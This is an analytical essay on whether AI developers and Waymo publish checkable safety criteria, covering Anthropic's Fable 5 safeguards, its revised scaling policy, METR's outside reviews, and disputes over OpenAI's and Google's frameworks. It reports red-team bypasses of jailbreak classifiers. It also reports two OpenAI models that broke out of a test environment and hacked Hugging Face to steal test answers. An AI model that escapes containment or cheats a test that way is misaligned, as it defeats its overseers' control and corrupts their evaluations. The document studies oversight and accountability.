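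The filings don't give the target for returning to freeways. While the restriction was in force, readers could learn from the June version, also published by NHTSA, that Waymo would improve the software and introduce "additional operational protocols". According to the July version, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other freeway hazards and slows down when it may be in one. Neither version gives the number of construction zones the new software handled in testing or the number of mistakes Waymo would accept.

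Without these figures, "appropriately addressed" could describe either a weak test or a much stronger one. Suppose the new software had passed 300 construction zones without wrongly entering one. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, so a fleet that met 1,000 zones a week could make ten such mistakes a week. After 30,000 clean passes, the upper limit for the same fleet would be one mistake every ten weeks.

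The construction-zone incidents that led to California's freeway ban in November have several possible explanations. Waymo may have met a target that was too loose, or it may have missed a strict one and relied on other evidence. The cars may also have made a rare mistake that even a strict target would allow. People at Waymo presumably know which explanation is right. The public can't tell from the filings, so it doesn't know whether Waymo should fix its target, its decision process or only its software.

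### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's plan to move from Mythos Preview to a general release raises the same problem, and the wording of its condition also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it needed to "make progress" on safeguards and that it would first try new ones on a less risky model. By late May it required "stronger cyber safeguards", according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, and by 2 June it required "highly robust" ones. Anthropic added that making them both strong and precise enough was a major challenge.

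When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it described its April condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". That wording is stricter than the April announcement's, since a company can make progress on blocking the worst outputs long before it can reliably prevent misuse. The difference may only be loose paraphrase. None of these descriptions includes a number or names a test.

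The safeguards use classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, to send risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like Waymo's board, Anthropic was deciding both whether and how to expand.

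Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, contains the closest thing to a threshold. It says the company did not expect the classifiers to be perfect but did expect them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The card did not make this a condition for release or define which bypasses would count as failure. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The safeguards therefore lasted only hours if any bypass counts as failure, but were still holding at release if only a universal jailbreak counts, though the institute had not finished testing. The institute also cautioned against using these times to compare safeguards,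 because it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

The system card also shows that the 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing mentioned in the launch announcement is an estimate from a public contest in which people attacked similar safeguards on a different model, Opus 4.8. In about 100,000 attempts, they found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks and no universal one. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself had 2,000 submissions and no successes. Unlike some real attackers, participants in these contests couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic disclosed all of these limits, but without counting rules set in advance, readers can't tell whether it had planned to count hours spent on Opus 4.8.

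In another test, an automated attacker that could rewind got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic argued that the remaining 5% didn't show a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. That may be right, but the company made the argument after it had the result, and outsiders don't know whether 10% would have delayed the launch.

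The card also helps to explain how Anthropic went in one week from having "yet to develop" the safeguards to releasing a model with them. The public contest had received its 100,000 attempts by 5 June, so very similar safeguards probably already existed when Anthropic published the earlier statement on 2 June. Some of what changed that week was therefore probably Anthropic's confidence in them. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to "us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". The safeguards may also have kept improving, since Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

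Anthropic had public thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they didn't require the new restrictions. Its compliance framework has two tiers for hacking ability. In the lower tier, a model gives meaningful help but still depends on people to complete large operations. In the upper tier, it can carry out whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed the model behind Fable 5 in the lower tier but added safeguards anyway because the model's test results were so strong. In biology, Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of the published threshold for helping to create novel weapons but was still worrying enough to restrict.

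This is good evidence for the argument from judgement, because a company that looked only at its published thresholds could have released the model with weaker protection. But outsiders could learn little from the public thresholds about the decision that mattered. Anthropic used its discretion to add safeguards in June, and it could also use that discretion to decide that weaker ones were enough.

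A dispute soon arose in which an agreed standard might have helped. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and regarded the bypass as minor. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

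Anthropic wrote afterwards that the industry had no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on added ability.

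Anthropic's diagnosis resembles Waymo's view that the industry has to agree on metrics before it can agree on numbers. But Anthropic could have published its own definition of a serious jailbreak before 9 June, even without a consensus. Officials might have rejected it or imposed the controls anyway, but they would have had the chance to object before customers were using the model.

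## The case for public goals, risk reports and confidential outside review

A company that expects its tests to go out of date may not be able to write a useful threshold a year ahead. It can still publish its goals, explain its decisions afterwards, and let an outsider read the evidence it keeps confidential. The freeway firm might announce a goal of halving its cars' mistakes around construction zones by next summer, publish a risk report twice a year, and give an inspector the driving logs. The public wouldn't know in advance which result would stop the launch, but it could compare the goal with the outcome, and the inspector would have checked the details.

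Anthropic moved to a version of this position in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### From commitments to recommendations

GovAI, an AI governance research group, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original promise to pause covered both development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with a table showing, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic promises to work towards the industry-wide recommendations, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

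For dangers that today's models may already pose, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for developers generally. It recommends that if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, the developer should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing classifiers, access controls and bug bounties, and expects to meet this recommendation continuously.

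The gap between the recommendations and Anthropic's own plans is much wider for models that could automate AI research. The recommended standard is that even a team backed by a leading state should be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get round its safeguards, and that no insider, including the chief executive, should be able to evade the rules on its use. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for problems. It could do all of this and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service can steal. The new policy requires Anthropic to describe such a shortfall in a report, whereas the old one would in principle have required a pause.

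Some if-then commitments remain, but they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their protections or delay. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

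This reverses the escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal, under which stopping was the default. Anthropic may now continue unless it is confident that its rivals are far behind or well protected, so it can continue when it is unsure about them.

### Why Anthropic gave up the old commitments

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published with the new policy. One reason was that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

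In the post, Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting RAND's strictest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

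The ambiguity explains less of the change than it might seem to. A rule can settle in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear, for example by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that the risk is low. Anthropic had in fact behaved this way, introducing stronger safeguards in May 2025 when it wasn't sure that they were necessary. By its own account, uncertainty mainly weakened its case for persuading governments and other companies to act. The cost of the higher levels is a better explanation for dropping the promise to pause, because there the old policy might have required Anthropic to stop for years while others continued. (A rule that can stop a launch also puts pressure on the staff who assess the risk.)

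A developer can set criteria for expanding access even when it is unsure what a model can do. Anthropic might not know whether a model could help build a weapon, but it could still decide how many days of expert attack the safeguards must withstand before more people get access.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A researcher might have joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause, and could not get those years back. Anthropic can correctly reply that it had always described the policy as a "living document", but a reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to update tests and safeguards while keeping the central promise.

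A more basic objection is that a promise isn't a commitment if its maker can rewrite it. If Anthropic will pause only for as long as it wants a policy that requires pausing, outsiders have learned its current intentions and little else. The objection is persuasive in the cases that matter most, when stopping would harm the company much more than the embarrassment of rewriting the policy. It is too strong as a general claim, because rewriting a public policy takes board approval and can damage a company's reputation, whereas dropping a private intention has almost no consequences. The new policy at least makes fewer promises that Anthropic may be unable to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle, but still expects the policy to have some influence on what the company does.

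### Goals with dates

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for improving safeguards, is supposed to replace some of the pressure that the old requirements put on staff. Anthropic wants the goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable". The reasoning is that a difficult goal with a date will make staff hurry only if it's possible to meet. Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it, but it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments.

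Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its goals nearly three months early. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, and it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It announced in October that it had done so, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

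This is more than Anthropic published in advance about the release of Fable 5. The goal had a measure, a date and a rough threshold, but its counting rules were looser. Anthropic would decide whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and the goal didn't specify which months of bounties would count. A company could pick favourable months without breaking such a goal, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

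Publishing a confidence level for each goal also lets outsiders check whether that confidence was justified. If "moderate" means about 60%, a company that sets ten independent goals at that level should meet about six. The chance of meeting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so a perfect record would suggest that the goals were easier than the company had claimed. To judge Anthropic this way, outsiders would need many more completed goals and would have to set aside those that measure activity more than results. For instance, Anthropic promised to launch ambitious security research projects and reported doing so by 2 April, less than six weeks after it published the new policy. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

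### Risk reports and when outsiders must review them

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report has to describe the evidence on each threat, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss missed roadmap goals and any notable ways the company's actual safeguards differed from those described in the last report. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of how that model changes the risks.

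The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each report and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps to choose Anthropic's directors. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This check is useful because that argument is the excuse a company under commercial pressure is most likely to use.

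Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. Outside reviewers receive a nearly complete version and publish their assessment, including whether they think the redactions were reasonable. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

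Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and has changed the definition twice. In version 3.0, the model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is much harder. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. Doubling every researcher's output might produce a far smaller gain.

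Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrows the definition further. Models count as highly capable if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and seems likely to accelerate further. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools doubled it back to normal, the model wouldn't count as highly capable. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. This makes sense for a threshold about runaway progress, but less sense as the trigger for outside review, because the public may want a second opinion well before progress runs away.

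Other revisions strengthened the review process. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, lets the trust demand a review and requires it to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic must also disclose every redaction in the public version. But the July revision reduced one internal check. Anthropic must now give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it.

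Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological weapons on 26 May. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one covers models that could replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. It seems to require a more capable model but a less destructive weapon. When Anthropic released Fable 5 two weeks later, it had presumably used the new definition to judge the model behind it. The public can compare the two definitions, but would need the full test results to tell whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

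### What METR found

METR has done most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's reports, and they are the best available evidence on whether confidential review works.

In May 2026, METR (2026), a confidential reviewer, publicly assessed the section of Anthropic's first risk report on whether AI could automate research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had based part of its argument on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vague, and had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

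But METR noted in its updated review that the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. The report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, and METR did not consider whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A review that covers only redactions can therefore miss the most important omissions, because a company doesn't have to redact what it never put in the report. In an earlier review, of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) did examine five redactions. It thought that revealing the text would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

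A November review gives stronger evidence of what access can add. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

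The public sentence contained nothing false, but it would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was on a question close to the one that decides whether its models are highly capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. METR also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. A review published that late can correct the public record but can't influence the decision to deploy. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report and sets a goal of having the report reviewed before the board sees it.

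### When the public can rely on a reviewer

The public can't check a confidential reviewer's evidence, so it has to judge the terms on which the reviewer works, starting with access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based another review, published in October, solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and called their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find a bad argument in it, but can't easily discover that the company ran a test, got a worrying result and left it out. In the same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

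A reviewer also has to be free to publish bad news. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It didn't veto or redact anything, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But even an unused veto makes published reviews less informative, because readers see only the reviews the company was willing to tolerate and can't know whether it blocked worse ones. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

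Independence is harder to establish. METR relies on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there, but it doesn't exclude friends of employees.

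METR's record partly answers this. METR said publicly that Anthropic's first risk report failed to support its own conclusion, which a reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have done. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk in both the May and November reviews, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to deploy.

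Gyges's other main objection is that METR has too little power. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can give the bank orders. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end METR's access. This difference is fundamental for an expansion decision, because a reviewer who can't delay a launch can only tell the public afterwards that it was a mistake.

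### Regulators as reviewers

Unlike METR, California's DMV can refuse a permit, and in November it ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways. It also published a few criteria in its April 2026 rules. A company with ordinary light vehicles must complete 50,000 autonomous test miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 before it can deploy them to the public.

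Those numbers leave nearly everything to the agency's judgement, as does the mileage for changing an existing permit. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the cars probably crash no more often than human ride-hail drivers, counting minor bumps. It would show almost nothing about serious injuries. The rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case, which the company files with the DMV.

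The public can therefore see the minimum mileage, the kinds of evidence the DMV requires and the DMV's decision, but not necessarily the argument that persuaded the agency. Filing a document with a public agency doesn't settle who may read it, as Waymo's lawsuit over its permit application showed. If the DMV lifts the freeway ban, people will know that Waymo satisfied the agency about construction zones, but they may not know how strong the evidence was unless the agency explains its decision.

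Federal review of AI models is much less open. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in the same month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

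The government hasn't published the criteria it applies. In early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether a model that reaches the market has passed a demanding test, a trivial one or none. They also can't rule out that officials treat companies differently for political reasons. Developers can't prepare safeguards to meet a standard they haven't seen.

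Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published the exact questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, developers could train models to avoid those questions and attackers would learn what officials worry about most. But the government could publish which dangers it tests for, how long a model's safeguards must withstand attack, who makes the decision, and how a company can appeal. California already tells companies what kind of safety case to submit without publishing the ones it receives.

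## Whether outsiders catch revised or broken criteria, and what follows

Publishing a criterion holds a developer to it only if somebody notices when the developer changes or breaks it, and if noticing makes a difference. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on both conditions. All four concern safety frameworks, because robotaxi companies have published too few thresholds for anyone to notice if they changed one. Two of the complaints in these episodes came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and alleged breaches of them, on a public dashboard called Watchtower.

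| Episode | Published criterion | Change or alleged breach | Who noticed, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test versions of a model fine-tuned for dangerous abilities | New framework drops most of this testing | A former employee, within a day | OpenAI kept the new framework |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect models from theft, including by most insiders | New version excludes more insiders, eight days before a launch | An outside researcher, after nine days | Anthropic kept the change |
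| OpenAI, February 2026 | Extra safeguards for models with high hacking ability | GPT-5.3-Codex released without them | The Midas Project, within five days | OpenAI promised clearer wording |
| Google, February 2026 | New tests after a material increase in performance | Gemini 3 Deep Think upgraded with no new published tests | The Midas Project, within about a week | Google said it had run more tests |

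### Two changed standards

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy then required for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The security requirements are meant to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

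The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the change the day after the launch, in a post collected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. He said a "sophisticated insider" meant any employee with access to systems that process the weights, which could include much of the technical staff. He doubted that Anthropic could protect a model from organised criminals without also protecting it from those employees, because hackers often break in through an employee's access.

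Anthropic had published its reasons in the policy's change log, so readers can weigh them against Greenblatt's reply. Anthropic expected weapons risks to come mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, which a universal jailbreak would make easier than theft would. For models that could do a junior researcher's job, it worried more about the model sabotaging work inside the company than about theft. Greenblatt replied that thieves might take a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread. He added that ASL-3 had to be strong enough for every model up to the next threshold, including some that might greatly speed up AI research.

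Anthropic dated and explained the change and posted a marked-up copy on its website, where it described the revision as minor, so the change was not strictly quiet, though Greenblatt called it that. Anthropic did not explain the timing. It had decided to prepare ASL-3 while Claude Sonnet 3.7 was still its latest model, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), so it probably could have given more notice.

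Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company may briefly have broken its own policy. He also listed innocent explanations, including that Anthropic may have used temporary measures the policy allowed, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, until the change took effect. Outsiders could prove that the standard had changed, but they couldn't see Anthropic's actual security.

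Outsiders could also miss a change by reading only a summary. The policy's change log for March 2025 records that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The shorter summary on Anthropic's website mentions the replacement but not the dropped commitment.

OpenAI's revision a month earlier fits the definition of a quiet revision better. An attacker could use fine-tuning, which is extra training that changes how a finished model behaves, to bring out abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the company's 2023 framework, describes how OpenAI would fine-tune a model for dangerous abilities and then test that version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testers to match the access that attackers are likely to have, "e.g. doing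 finetuning if the weights will be released". A footnote adds that versions fine-tuned from a model below the danger threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

The framework's change log lists twelve changes, but not this one. One entry is "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", which covers the subject but doesn't show that OpenAI had relaxed a requirement. The list in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also omits the change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed within a day and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

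The reduction is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI still promised to test a version of each model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which serves part of the same purpose. It also promised to reassess an existing model if it let customers fine-tune that model. The change log would have been better if it had mentioned both promises.

Announcing a change may attract more criticism than leaving it out. OpenAI announced that it would stop treating persuasion as a tracked risk and that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Most of the critics whom Goldman and Kahn quote discuss those two changes, and only Adler raises the change on fine-tuning, which OpenAI did not announce. One news article is weak evidence, but a company that wanted less criticism could unfortunately conclude from it that it should leave changes unannounced.

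### Two disputes over compliance

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High ability in cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's framework. For large-scale internal use of models at that level, the framework lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which are protections against a model that deceives or works against its developers.

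In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI described its monitoring of internal models and conceded that it would not be adequate for the report that its framework requires on such safeguards. The monitoring is asynchronous, so it can review what a model has done but cannot stop it. But OpenAI also said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

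Within five days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

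The disputed phrase does appear in the framework, in a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. According to the risk column, a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass OpenAI's controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible, since the safeguards in a row presumably address the risks beside them, but a reader checking what the company must do would look in the safeguards column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the 2025 version, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards.

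Even OpenAI's reading requires evidence that the model lacks autonomy. Under the framework, a developer can claim "lack of autonomous capability" in a safeguards report and support the claim with tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of this kind and had relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

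OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in hacking, but applied safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no definitive proof about autonomy, yet it applied the less demanding rule there. Readers can see the inconsistency from the published documents alone, which is a point in favour of publishing them.

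The same safeguards came up again in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models had reportedly worked independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

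Johnston and others also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the July attack met this definition on a plain reading, but conceded that the first test might require more serious flaws than those the models had used. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

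By December OpenAI had rated two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That rating doesn't show whether the July models had already reached the Critical threshold.

Google's case depends on less evidence. On 12 February 2026, the company upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that the group asked Google whether it had published any such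 evaluations.

A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

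That inference is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The score comparison is also imperfect, because some of the gain could come from letting the same model think for longer. And if Google did run additional tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, even though it didn't publish the results. The Midas Project noticed that something had changed and asked about it, but couldn't check either of the answers it received.

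### What it takes to notice

Outsiders caught the two revisions because they could compare the old and new texts. Anthropic makes this fairly easy. It lists every version of its policy by date and includes marked-up copies for the smaller updates. It lists no marked-up copy for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's description of the changes or compare the documents line by line.

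The criteria also have to be worded precisely enough for outsiders to tell when they have been broken. If the freeway firm promises 3 million miles without an injury crash before it launches, and launches after 2.5 million, the breach is clear. xAI's numerical limit on how often a model may lie in a benchmark is similarly easy to check. But reasonable people can disagree for months about what counts as a "material increase in performance" or a "hardened" target, and the developer can usually release its model in the meantime.

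Catching revised or broken criteria also takes time. Greenblatt wrote that this sort of criticism was "quite time consuming and costly for me", and that for this reason he had never made public some specific concerns about AI companies. He expected that other people had done the same. The known cases are therefore probably an undercount, and detection depends on a few researchers, former employees and small watchdog groups, who could all move on to other work.

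Some breaches are hard for outsiders to detect unless the company reports them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways in which it had not followed the policy exactly. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An outsider without access to its testing records would have struggled to find most of them. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work.

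We also can't tell from a list of known cases how often developers depart from their published criteria, because nobody has counted the times they complied. Such departures have been measured better in medicine, where researchers register the outcomes a clinical trial will measure in advance, for much the same reason that a developer might publish a threshold. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its registered plan.

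They found discrepancies that called for a correction letter in 58 of 67 trials (87%). On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters (40%) after a median delay of 99 days. A published letter doesn't change the original paper, so the rate of corrections was presumably lower.

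Most of the registered plans had already been available to the journals' editors and reviewers. Publication made it possible to find the discrepancies, but people found large numbers of them only when a team set out to check every trial. AI frameworks should be easier to monitor in one respect, because there are few of them. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. One or two full-time staff could compare every new version with the last. Checking whether the companies kept their promises would be much harder because, unlike trial results, most of a developer's tests don't appear in a journal.

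### What critics obtained

There is no public record that any of the four developers restored the earlier criterion, withdrew the model or paid a fine because of these complaints. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders stayed in force for nine months, until the company replaced the whole policy. OpenAI was still using its 2025 framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. When Nolan asked about that release, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

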